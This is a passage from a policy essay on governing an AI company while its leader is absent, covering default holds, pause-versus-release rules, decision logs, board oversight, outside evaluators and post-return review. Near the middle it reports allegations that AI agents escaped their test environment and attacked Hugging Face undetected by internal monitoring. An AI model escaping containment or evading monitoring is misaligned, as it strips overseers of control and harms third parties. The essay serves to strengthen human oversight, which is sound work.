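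Two features of these laws would not transfer easily to AI companies. British regulators can refuse a candidate and discipline a temporary manager, while an AI company's board would have to do this without the support of an outside regulator. American law can treat an unauthorised official's act as if it had never happened, but no ruling can recall published model weights. For reserved decisions, the release system should therefore block all file uploads until the leader or the board approves the release.

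## When the leader cannot be reached: wait, hold or decide

A deputy who calls the leader and gets no reply still has a decision to make, and instructions that end at "ask the leader" leave the deputy to guess. Any rule that requires a deputy to ask therefore needs a default action for when no answer comes within a set time.

A hold, the obvious default, keeps the present state in place until someone with authority decides, so it is safe only if the present state is safe. During a hold, a new model awaiting approval stays inside the company, but a released model that is helping people attack hospitals stays in use. Continuing as usual was dangerous in July 1988, when the managers of two North Sea oil platforms kept production going while a third platform, connected to theirs by pipeline, was on fire.

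### Piper Alpha and the platforms that kept pumping

Piper Alpha, an Occidental Petroleum platform about 120 miles from Aberdeen, exploded around 10 p.m. on July 6, 1988. The disaster killed 167 people, including two rescuers, and 61 of the 226 people on board survived. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry, which published its report in November 1990.

The explosion wrecked the control room and the radio room, so Piper Alpha lost contact with the neighbouring platforms almost at once. Oil from Texaco's Tartan platform flowed to Occidental's Claymore platform and then joined Piper Alpha's oil in a shared pipeline to shore. Macleod and Richardson write in *Piper Alpha* that a valve at Piper Alpha's end apparently didn't close tightly, so oil from the other two platforms ran backwards into the fire. The burning oil heated the gas pipes until the first one burst at about 10:20. They think nothing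 could have saved the platform after that.

Tartan began shutting down oil production at about 10:40 and Claymore at about 11:00. Their crews could see the fire but didn't feel able to stop production without instructions from shore, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. Steve Rae, an electrician who survived the disaster, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018) that Claymore's manager had waited for permission from Occidental's emergency centre on land.

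It is less certain how many lives a faster shutdown would have saved. Rae thought the fire might have burned out without the fuel from the other platforms. Macleod and Richardson think that stopping the oil earlier would probably have made a difference, but that emptying the gas lines almost certainly would not, because it would have taken too long. *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) treats the backward flow of oil only as a possibility. The first gas pipe burst just 20 minutes after the explosion, so even a rule that gave staff onshore half an hour to answer the managers would have been too slow.

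The manager on Piper Alpha seemed to be in shock and never ordered an evacuation. Under Occidental's procedures, the crew were supposed to go to the lifeboats, but fire and smoke blocked the way. Many men gathered in the accommodation block to wait for instructions, and at least 81 died there. The explosion had destroyed the public address system, so even a calm manager would have had trouble reaching them. Those who survived climbed down to the sea or jumped. Colleagues may be slow to see that somebody else needs to take over when a leader in shock is still present.

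Cullen found the managers of Claymore and Tartan "ill-prepared for an emergency on another platform". According to Human Factors 101's summary of the inquiry, joint exercises would have prevented much of the delay and indecision. The procedures for coordinating the three platforms relied on communication between them, so they didn't cover a loss of contact. Rae added that Occidental had temporarily promoted several of Piper Alpha's production staff, who did not fully know their new responsibilities.

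Piper Alpha's fire pumps also had an unsafe default. They could start automatically, but staff switched them to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that no diver would be sucked into an intake. Divers worked there so often that the pumps were on manual most of the time. On the night of the disaster, somebody had to start them by hand, and nobody could get through the smoke and flames. Other platforms switched off the automatic start only while divers were close to the intakes. An AI company would have the same weakness if its monitoring system only sent alerts and every shutdown had to be done by a person who might be asleep.

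The Piper Alpha disaster probably began when the night shift started a second pump to replace one that had failed. Without a replacement, production would have had to stop. The crew apparently didn't know that maintenance workers had removed the second pump's safety valve. The permit that recorded this was not with the pump's own paperwork. The disaster therefore doesn't show that acting quickly is right in general. The crew needed to know that everything was in order before starting the pump, whereas the managers of neighbouring platforms needed to know only that their oil might be feeding a fire before stopping its flow.

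### Defaults for an AI company

The right default depends on what will continue if nobody acts. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Situation | What continues if nobody acts | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| New model awaiting release | The model stays inside the company | Hold |
| Released model that may be causing serious harm | Outsiders keep using it | Restrict or withdraw it after 15 minutes |
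| Training run with a security alert | The run continues | Pause it after 30 minutes unless staff establish a false alarm |
| Security hole that only a new version can close | The hole stays open | Switch off the affected feature, or release a narrow fix with a second approval |

How long staff wait for the leader's answer should depend on how quickly the harm could grow, not on how long the leader usually takes to reply. If staff have already confirmed serious harm, they should act first and call the leader afterwards.

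The company also has to define silence, for example as no answer from either the leader or the next person on the list of deputies. A reply such as "I'll look at it later" should count as no answer. Silence should never count as approval of a reserved decision. Otherwise a deputy could write "I'll publish the weights on Friday unless I hear from you" to a leader in intensive care and treat the unread message as consent.

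### Nuclear authority granted in advance

Armed forces have gone furthest in planning for when leaders cannot be reached. In the 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised a few senior American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no way to reach him. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes the detailed instructions, parts of which are still secret.

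The instructions applied only to major attacks, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a large assault on important American forces abroad. This limit was meant to keep a minor clash from triggering a nuclear response. The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or someone empowered to act for him. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a 1957 draft that limited commanders to the necessary weapons and targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately.

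Eisenhower tightened the wording himself because he didn't want anyone to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He also wanted the deputy defence secretary, Thomas Gates, to meet the commanders and make sure they all understood the instructions the same way.

The instructions still carried serious risks. The surviving text of the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance. But once he had established that communication was impossible, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States", even though a storm or a broken cable can also cut communications. Burr also points out that the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear attacks on forces overseas from conventional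 ones. If Soviet-led troops had overrun American forces in West Germany with conventional weapons, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson apparently kept the instructions in force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*.

A broader trigger makes a deputy more likely to act in time, but also more likely to act by mistake. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, L the harm from failing to act in a real emergency, and W the harm from acting in a false one. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p is greater than W / (W + L). If the two harms are equal, the deputy should act only if the emergency is more likely real than not. If failing to act would be 99 times as bad as acting by mistake, any chance above 1% is enough. Eisenhower's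 problem was hard because both harms were enormous.

In Britain, the prime minister handwrites the same "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed Britain and killed everyone in authority. Forces News reports that each letter stays unread in a safe inside another safe. The letter is thought to tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgment, or to put the submarine under American or Australian command. The government has not confirmed these options, and the Ministry of Defence says it holds no information on them (Pashby, in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains*).

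A letter can also become out of date. Nobody can replace it while the submarine is on patrol, so a boat that sailed shortly before Tony Blair replaced John Major in 1997 carried Major's letter (Naval Gazing, 2026). An AI company that left sealed instructions in a safe could have the same problem after each change in its safety policy. A submarine commander also cannot ask a dead prime minister to explain an unclear sentence. A company has much less need for secrecy, so its leader should go through any advance instructions with the deputy, as Gates was supposed to do with the commanders. The instructions should carry a date and lapse when the policy changes.

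Companies should copy the limits on these nuclear arrangements more readily than the powers they grant. Eisenhower let deputies take an irreversible step because an attack might destroy American forces before they could respond. An AI release can nearly always wait, so the authority a company gives deputies in advance should mostly be for stopping things, with a narrow exception for urgent fixes.

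### Should it be easier to pause a model than to release one?

An uneven rule would let any competent deputy pause a training run or withdraw a model, but only the leader or the board could approve a major release. One reason is that a mistaken pause is usually easier to undo than a mistaken release.

The number of people who can act alone also matters. Suppose five deputies each have a 10% chance of judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are unrelated. If any one of them may approve the release, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A team that wants to launch could ask each deputy in turn until one approves. Now suppose each deputy has a 60% chance of noticing a real danger. If any one of them may stop the model, the chance that at least one will notice is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%.

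The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If each of the five would wrongly pause a harmless model 10% of the time, the company would pause 41% of its harmless models. Customers might stop relying on its service, and staff might start ignoring pauses. A manager could also pause a rival's project to win an argument. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the most cautious deputy would in effect set the company's policy, which is drift if the leader was willing to accept more risk.

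These are good reasons to limit the power to pause, but they do not justify giving the power to release to just as many people. A company can have someone outside the dispute review each pause within a day. "Competent" should mean trained and on duty, so that one angry employee or a stolen password can't shut down the service.

Permission to pause alone may not be enough either, because a deputy worried about overstepping may hesitate, as the crews of Claymore and Tartan did. For the clearest dangers, the instructions should require the deputy to pause, so that stopping is the expected choice.

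### When a hold leaves people exposed

The uneven rule works badly when safety depends on releasing something. Suppose the leader is on a flight when attackers discover a way to make a released model reveal other customers' files, and only a new version can prevent it. Holding that version back would leave every customer exposed.

The deputy should first look for a way to stop the harm without a release, such as switching off the model's access to files or returning to an earlier version. Neither is always safe, because the earlier version may have a different flaw, and hospitals or security teams may depend on the disabled feature. Withdrawing a model that defenders are using during a cyberattack could help the attackers.

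If switching the model off would do more harm than fixing it, the deputy should be able to release a narrow fix with a second approval. The fix should go only to existing users, contain no new features and pass the same dangerous-capability tests as any minor update. Staff should keep the old version so they can go back to it. These limits matter because a team in a hurry could describe an ordinary launch as a security fix. If the new version is also much more capable, it is a new release, and the deputy should restrict the old model and call the board.

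None of this works for published weights, because nobody has to switch to the corrected version.

### Illustration: ten days of delay against a billion-dollar mistake

The figures in this example are invented. Holding back a model costs $2 million a day, and the leader should return in 10 days, so waiting costs $20 million. There is a 5% chance that releasing the model would cause $1 billion of harm. With staged access on its own servers, the company could notice the problem and avert 90% of that harm, but it could avert none if it published the weights.

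| | Staged access | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the release is a mistake | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Expected loss at a 5% chance | $5 million | $50 million |
| Cost of waiting 10 days | $20 million | $20 million |
| Better choice | Limited release | Hold |
| Break-even chance of a mistake | 20% | 2% |

Holding a release is better than going ahead when the chance of a mistake is above the break-even chance, which is the cost of waiting divided by the harm from a mistake. The break-even chance is 20% for staged access ($20 million divided by $100 million) and 2% for published weights.

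The same figures support the uneven rule. Pausing a released model for a day would cost $2 million, so a pause that could prevent $1 billion of harm is worthwhile whenever the chance of that harm is above 0.2%. A deputy therefore needs much less evidence to pause a model than to withhold it from a limited release.

The calculation leaves out two things that could change the answer. First, a limited release may recover only part of the revenue that the delay would cost, though it is still better than waiting if it recovers more than a quarter of that revenue, or $5 million. Second, the leader might approve the same mistake after returning. Holding back the weights is worth $20 million only if the leader would catch at least 40% of such mistakes, since 40% of the $50 million expected loss is $20 million.

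A favourable result doesn't give the deputy any new powers. If the company lets only the leader or the board approve a release, the deputy can use the calculation to decide how urgently to call the board, but not to approve the release.

### An absence that keeps getting longer

Suppose the leader doesn't return on day 10, and the doctors now expect the absence to last another 20 days. Waiting will cost a further $40 million, which is still less than the $50 million expected loss from publishing the weights. The $20 million already lost shouldn't count, because the company can't recover it whatever it does next. The product team might add it and argue that waiting costs $60 million, which would wrongly make publishing look like the better choice.

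On day 30, the doctors expect the leader to be absent for another 30 days. Waiting that long would cost a further $60 million, so publishing the weights looks better even if earlier losses are ignored. The break-even chance has risen from 2% to 6%. The case for release has improved only because the leader is still ill, since nobody has learned anything new about the model. Fidji Simo's leave from OpenAI shows that such extensions are realistic.

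At this point, having the board review the evidence and decide is a better option than releasing immediately or waiting another month. If the board can do this within three days, the delay costs only $6 million. The board might catch fewer mistakes than the leader, but it can question the safety staff and outside testers.

On these figures, it would have been better to go to the board on the first day than to wait. Boards can't take every decision that comes up during a short holiday, so a company could let the deputy wait until the leader first misses a return date. The decision should then pass to the board automatically. If the deputy has to request the transfer, a deputy who wants to release the model may prefer to wait until the figures favor release. If nobody can reach the board, the hold on the release should continue.

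### Unreliable estimates and catastrophic harm

The 5% chance of a mistake is the least certain figure in the example. A deputy who put it at 1% would calculate an expected loss of $10 million from publishing the weights, which would favor release. Past releases can't show which estimate is right. A company has an 82% chance of making 20 releases without a mistake if the true chance is 1% per release, and a 36% chance if it is 5%, so a perfect record would favor the lower estimate without ruling out the higher one.

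The case for a limited release depends less on this estimate. If the chance of a mistake were 15% instead of 5%, the expected loss would be $15 million, still below the cost of waiting. The case depends more on the claim that the company can avert 90% of the harm. If the true share is 50%, the expected loss at a 5% chance of a mistake is $25 million, and holding is the better choice. The break-even share is 60%. Before relying on staged access, the company should test how quickly staff can detect misuse and withdraw the model.

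The calculation also treats a dollar of harm to outsiders as equal to a dollar of lost revenue. A deputy whose budget includes the revenue but not the harm may not weigh them equally. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch should therefore estimate the harm.

Rare catastrophes make the choice harder still. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the model causes $100 billion of harm before anyone can withdraw it adds $100 million to the expected loss, which makes even the limited release much worse than waiting. A 1-in-10,000 chance adds only $10 million, and the limited release is still better than waiting, with an expected loss of $15 million. The decision therefore depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can reliably tell apart for a new kind of model.

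A company should therefore ask whether a release could plausibly cause severe harm, as defined in its safety framework, before calculating the cost of delay. If it could, the deputy should hold the release and take it to the board, however expensive the delay becomes.

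## Checking the deputy's decisions during the absence and after it

Limits on a deputy work only if somebody finds out when the deputy crosses them. The *Fitzgerald*'s captain didn't know that his ship had already passed too close to three others that night, because he depended on the officer of the deck to tell him. An AI company can do some checks while the leader is away, when it may still be possible to stop a mistake. Other checks have to wait until the leader returns.

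### Checks while the leader is away

A second approver is useful only if they examine the evidence independently. Suppose a deputy would wrongly approve 10 of every 100 unsafe changes. A second approver who studies the test results and misses 30% of the problems would let three of those ten through. One who reads only the deputy's summary might let all ten through, because whatever misled the deputy is probably in the summary too. The approver should therefore get the results directly from the testers and write down a view before seeing the deputy's.

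The approver shouldn't report to the deputy, because the deputy could then affect the approver's pay and promotion. The deputy also shouldn't be able to choose among several approvers, because the deputy could then ask each in turn until one agreed.

The deputy should also keep a decision log that gives reasons as well as results. An entry might read: "June 12, 4:10 p.m. I extended the cybersecurity features from 20 customers to 45 for 14 days. No test score is higher than the last reviewed version's. The head of safety agreed at 3:30. My main doubt is that we have no tests in Portuguese, and six of these customers work in it. I'll reverse this if monitoring flags more than two accounts." The last two sentences are the most useful to a reviewer because they record what worried the deputy before anyone knew the outcome.

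If the release system rejects any change without a log entry, the log doesn't depend on someone remembering to update it, unlike xAI's published prompts. The deputy should be able to add corrections but not edit old entries.

A board committee should receive a short report every week. The deputy has a reason to leave out bad news, since candid reports make the deputy easier to overrule. The release system should therefore supply the basic figures automatically, including the numbers of decisions in each class, exceptions granted and objections received. The head of safety should also speak to the committee at least once without the deputy present.

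Staff who see something wrong need a way to reach a director without going through the deputy. A promise not to punish them is only part of the protection, because they also notice what happens to colleagues. Zvi describes OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers who had been closely involved with an outside report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had improperly shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Zvi thinks the dismissals could discourage others from talking to outside assessors, whether or not they were justified. A company can reduce employees' uncertainty by listing in advance what they may tell a director or an assessor without permission.

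### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long argued about how a legislature can control officials who know more than it does. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrol" oversight from "fire alarm" oversight. In the first, legislators routinely inspect a sample of an agency's actions for violations. In the second, they set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, complain and seek a remedy.

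McCubbins and Schwartz argued that what looks like neglect of oversight by Congress is often a sensible preference for alarms over patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on decisions that nobody objects to, and it can still miss the ones that matter. With alarms, other people do most of the searching. Legislators also get more credit for answering a complaint than for preventing a problem that voters never hear about. *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's point that routine oversight takes time and effort but does little to help members of Congress get re-elected.

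These incentives explain why Congress waits for complaints, but they are a weaker reason to think it should. A board that waits for complaints also saves time, but it may not learn of a problem until customers have been harmed.

Fire alarms fail when the people who could complain don't know about the decision, are happy with it, or are afraid to speak. All three can happen with an internal release. Outsiders don't know about it, the employees who get the stronger model are pleased to have it, and a junior researcher with doubts may not want to challenge an acting chief executive. An alarm can also come too late. If a deputy publishes a model's weights on Friday, nobody can recall them on Monday, even if someone then makes a well-founded complaint.

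Patrols fail when inspections are rare, when the deputy chooses what the inspectors see, or when inspectors check only that the paperwork exists. They can also fail when everyone thinks somebody else is doing them. If five directors are allowed to inspect the log, it's quite possible that none will, so the board should name one to do it.

In OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in July 2026, an outside company raised the alarm after OpenAI's internal monitoring had failed, though no public account links the incident to a leader's absence. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that in the weeks before the incident OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported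 it days later. The attack had lasted about two and a half days.

These are allegations in a lawsuit. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

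An alarm also has to be believable. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a split between scholars who assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up, and scholars who assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. A board faces the same uncertainty when it receives a complaint from a team whose launch the deputy has just refused, because the team could be right or just disappointed. The board can check the complaint against the decision log, so patrols and alarms work better together.

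### The GPT-4 test in India

In one case involving Microsoft and OpenAI, a model reached the public without a required approval. The companies' joint Deployment Safety Board was meant to review powerful models before their first release, and Microsoft dates the board's procedures to 2021. OpenAI (2023) said that either company needed the board's approval to deploy a model above a certain capability threshold, and that GPT-4 was the first model to exceed it.

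In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on users of its Bing search engine in India without that approval, according to a *New Yorker* investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises the investigation, which drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and the users didn't know they were part of it.

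OpenAI's independent directors learned of the missing approval by chance. Keach Hagey reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Sam Altman had been at the meeting but hadn't told them, as Windows Central also reports.

Microsoft told the *New York Times* in 2024 that the tests in India hadn't used GPT-4, but later acknowledged that they had included results from an early version of the model. Microsoft said the joint board hadn't reviewed the tests beforehand but had approved them afterwards. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed allegations in the reporting on Altman's dismissal, according to Windows Central.

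Nobody was standing in for Altman when this approval was missed, and the people who should have obtained it or told the directors were at work. But a deputy could have missed an approval in the same way, and the directors would have had no better means of finding out.

A warning from outside the company was unlikely to help. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have used the Bing chatbot months before its unsettling conversations became famous. Users could complain that the chatbot was rude or strange, but they could not know that the company needed a safety board's permission to release it. The employee in the hallway did know, but the warning worked only because he or she happened to meet a director.

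A simple patrol could have found the problem sooner. Once a week, someone outside the product team could compare the models in use with the list of approvals. They should report any model without an approval directly to a director. The check doesn't require judging whether a model is safe, so a deputy would find it hard to dispute.

### Outside evaluators who stay when a leader leaves

An outside evaluator under contract can keep monitoring a company while its leader is in hospital. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings,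 but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report. Some outside evaluators might therefore see a deputy's decision while others might not.

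Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable for decisions whose evidence it can't publish in full, since some of that evidence could help malicious actors or competitors. The same difficulty affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study, published three weeks later, of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely.

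Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the details would have shown other developers how to go faster. That is a good reason to keep evidence from the public, but the company's directors should still see the unredacted version.

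The four assessors at OpenAI work under stricter terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, starting in early December, to examine the company's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can request redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not "employee-like".

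Two of Transluce's terms would still help during a leader's absence. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused, so the public would learn if a deputy refused one. It can also take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings.

OpenAI's rules are less helpful to an employee who wants to raise an alarm. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, another of the assessors, must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. None of the assessors has access to the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told the US radio network NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that the company expects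 its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

According to Zvi, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

Evaluators also have limited time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. In six days on site, an evaluator may not find one irregular approval among thousands of messages, especially if nobody has asked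 them to look for it.

Apparently, no outside evaluator has yet checked deputies' decisions. Zvi points out that none of the four OpenAI assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. If a deputy approved a release without authority during Transluce's assessment, checking that approval would fall outside Transluce's task. The gap may narrow in early 2027, when OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a longer assessment that includes information on how test results are used in release decisions. A company that wants outside evaluators to check deputies' decisions should give them the list of who may approve what, the current notice of any absence and the decision log.

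### The committee that can halt a release

In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the authority of the company's Safety and Security Committee to delay a major release until safety concerns were resolved. At that point, the basis for this authority was the company's own statement.

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring on terms that let the company's safety committee require additional safeguards, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) refers to a year and a half of investigation and to concessions meant to ensure that OpenAI put safety first.

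The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company board's meetings as an observer. Someone standing in for the chief executive therefore doesn't choose the committee's members and can't overrule them. The committee can block a launch but can't launch anything itself, which fits the principle that stopping should be easier than releasing.

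The committee can halt a release only if it hears about it in time, and OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee that the committee will receive each decision. Because the agreements refer to halting a release, it is less clear whether the committee could stop a deputy from giving more employees access to a dangerous model. There is little public evidence of how the power works in practice. In late 2025, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality.

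A company with such a committee could require a deputy to give the committee 72 hours' notice before any release outside the company, except for urgent security fixes. If the committee didn't object, the deputy could go ahead with decisions within their powers, but silence wouldn't count as approval of a reserved decision. Any two members should be able to order a short halt, because the chair may also be away.

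### The review when the leader returns

The review should start with decisions that could still be doing harm. On the leader's first day back, the leader and a director could go through a list of everything the deputy released or loosened that is still in effect. They could finish reviewing all release decisions within a week, and a sample of the rest within a month. These periods are illustrative. If the leader is still recovering, the director should start without them.

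An internal auditor or an independent director should choose which decisions to examine and gather the evidence. The deputy should explain their reasons but not choose the cases. The leader knows best what the policy was supposed to mean, but may want to protect a friend or blame the deputy for a launch that the leader would also have approved. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that the heads of congressional committees can use oversight to make themselves look good to voters and interest groups, and a returning chief executive may want to impress the board in the same way.

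If the leader never returns, the board should run the review, because a deputy who was given the job permanently would otherwise be reviewing their own decisions.

The leader or the board can ratify each decision (adopt it as their own), amend it or reverse it. An amendment might keep a new feature but cut the number of customers who have it from 400 to 50. Whoever makes the choice should put it in writing, because people will slowly come to see a deputy's decision as policy if nobody mentions it.

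A leader shouldn't ratify a deputy's decision after reading only a one-line summary. Under American law on agents, a person who ratifies an agent's act without knowing the important facts generally isn't bound by the ratification. Ratification also shouldn't hide a breach of the rules. If a deputy made a reserved decision alone, the record should show that they lacked authority, even if they chose well. The company could require the board to ratify such decisions. This would be milder than the Vacancies Act, which bars ratification of certain unauthorised acts.

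The leader also needs to decide separately whether the deputy followed the policy and what the company should do now. If hospitals have come to rely on a feature that the deputy should not have approved, withdrawing it suddenly could do more harm than keeping it with extra monitoring. The leader could then ratify the approval for those hospitals and state that doing so sets no precedent.

Some decisions leave little to reverse.

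| What the deputy did | What the leader can still do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Gave customers access through the company's servers | Withdraw access | Anything they have already made, such as a working cyberattack |
| Published a model's weights | Remove the download | Every copy that people have already made |
| Let more employees use a stronger model | End their access | The code it wrote, and any newer model it helped to train |
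| Deleted monitoring logs | Restore a backup, if there is one | A gap in the evidence |
| Refused or delayed a launch | Approve it | The weeks that customers went without |

The joint board's later approval of the India test had the same limit. It could settle whether the companies accepted the test, but people in India had already used the model.

### How many decisions to check

Suppose a deputy made 40 decisions, three of which departed from the leader's policy, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The chance that all three departures are among the 30 unchecked decisions is (30 × 29 × 28) / (40 × 39 × 38), or 41%, so the reviewer has a 59% chance of catching at least one. Checking 20 decisions at random raises that chance to 88%, and the reviewer would need to check 25 to reach 95%.

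| Decisions reviewed | Chance of catching at least one departure | Chance of catching all three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59% | 1% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |
| 30 | 99% | 41% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% |

These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every departure in the sample. Even then, finding none in a sample of ten is weak evidence that the deputy followed the policy, since this would happen 41% of the time if the deputy had departed from it three times. A reviewer who finds a departure should examine more decisions, because a sample rarely includes every departure.

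Sampling can reveal a deputy's habits but is a poor way to find a single disastrous decision. If only one of the 40 decisions was a dangerous release, a random sample of ten would miss it 75% of the time. The reviewer should therefore check every release decision and sample the others.

If six of the 40 were release decisions, the reviewer checks all six and a random ten of the other 34, for 16 in total. This catches any departure among the releases. If all three departures are among the ordinary decisions, the chance of catching at least one is 66%, compared with 80% for a random 16 of all 40. The company becomes somewhat less likely to catch small departures so that it never overlooks a large one, which is usually a good tradeoff.

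Somebody other than the deputy should draw the sample, and only after the absence ends, because a deputy who knew in advance which decisions would be checked could take more care over those. The sample should come from the release system's records as well as the log, because an entry missing from the log may be the most important departure.

### Signs of drift

A committee that reads weekly reports can notice a change in the decisions before the leader returns. A rise in exceptions is the easiest sign to measure. Suppose the leader usually allowed two exceptions in every 20 decisions. If the underlying rate is still 10%, a deputy will grant four or more in 20 about 13% of the time, so four isn't much to worry about. Six or more would happen only about 1% of the time and is worth discussing with the deputy.

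Reviews may also get shorter. The committee can count the days between the final test results and approval, then compare that number with similar releases before the absence. Better tools can shorten a review without making it worse, so the committee should also ask which tests, if any, staff left out.

Review time can also shrink while the leader is present. The Sun Journal reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured in spring 2024 to rush a new testing procedure so that GPT-4o could launch in May. The company's leaders had set the date, and staff had received invitations to a launch party before testing began. A deputy who later copied that timetable could reasonably have claimed to follow the leader's practice. A committee therefore needs review times from several earlier releases, not only the most recent one.

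Relabelling is harder to spot because each label may look reasonable. If minor updates rise from half of all updates to nine-tenths, the company may be making smaller changes, or staff may be avoiding full reviews. Test scores can help distinguish the two explanations. If the limit for a minor update is a two-point increase in dangerous capability, a series of updates at 1.8 or 1.9 suggests somebody is designing or describing them to stay under the limit.

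Fewer written objections might mean that the deputy is making better decisions, or that colleagues have stopped expecting an answer. To find out which, the director who reads the log could ask two or three of the people who used to object most often.

### Hindsight and timid deputies

A reviewer who knows how a decision turned out will find it hard to judge fairly. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Caplan, Posner and Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had ended in injury. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of "appropriate" ratings was 31 percentage points lower when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one.

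A company can partly correct for this by giving reviewers the log and the original test results without the outcome. The leader should also write down what they would have decided before learning the outcome. This won't work for failures that have been in the news, but it will for most of the sample. Hiding the outcome also helps prevent a lucky result from making a careless decision look wise.

The reviewer could also receive a few of the leader's decisions from before the absence, without being told who made which. If the reviewer finds as many departures from policy among the leader's decisions as among the deputy's, the policy is probably unclear and the deputy isn't the main problem.

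A more serious objection is that review makes deputies timid. A deputy who expects every decision to be criticised may refuse sensible launches or, worse, delay stopping a dangerous run. Feinstein found in *Congress in the Administrative State* that congressional oversight hearings have a sizeable effect on how agencies behave. If review has a similar effect inside companies, it could improve or worsen a deputy's behaviour, depending on how well it is designed.

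Reviewing refusals and delays as well as approvals would mean that doing nothing is no longer the safe choice for the deputy's career. The leader can also be strict about breaches of procedure and more forgiving about errors of judgment, as Aghion and Tirole's work on authority suggests. For emergency pauses, the company could go further and promise in advance not to penalize anyone for an honest mistake.

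Ratification can also make deputies bolder, because a leader who adopts a decision in writing shares responsibility for it. A deputy who knows the leader will do this within a week has less reason to put off every hard decision until the leader returns. Some timidity will remain, and the company should accept it for irreversible releases, because delaying a few launches does less harm than having a deputy who publishes model weights without worrying about the review.
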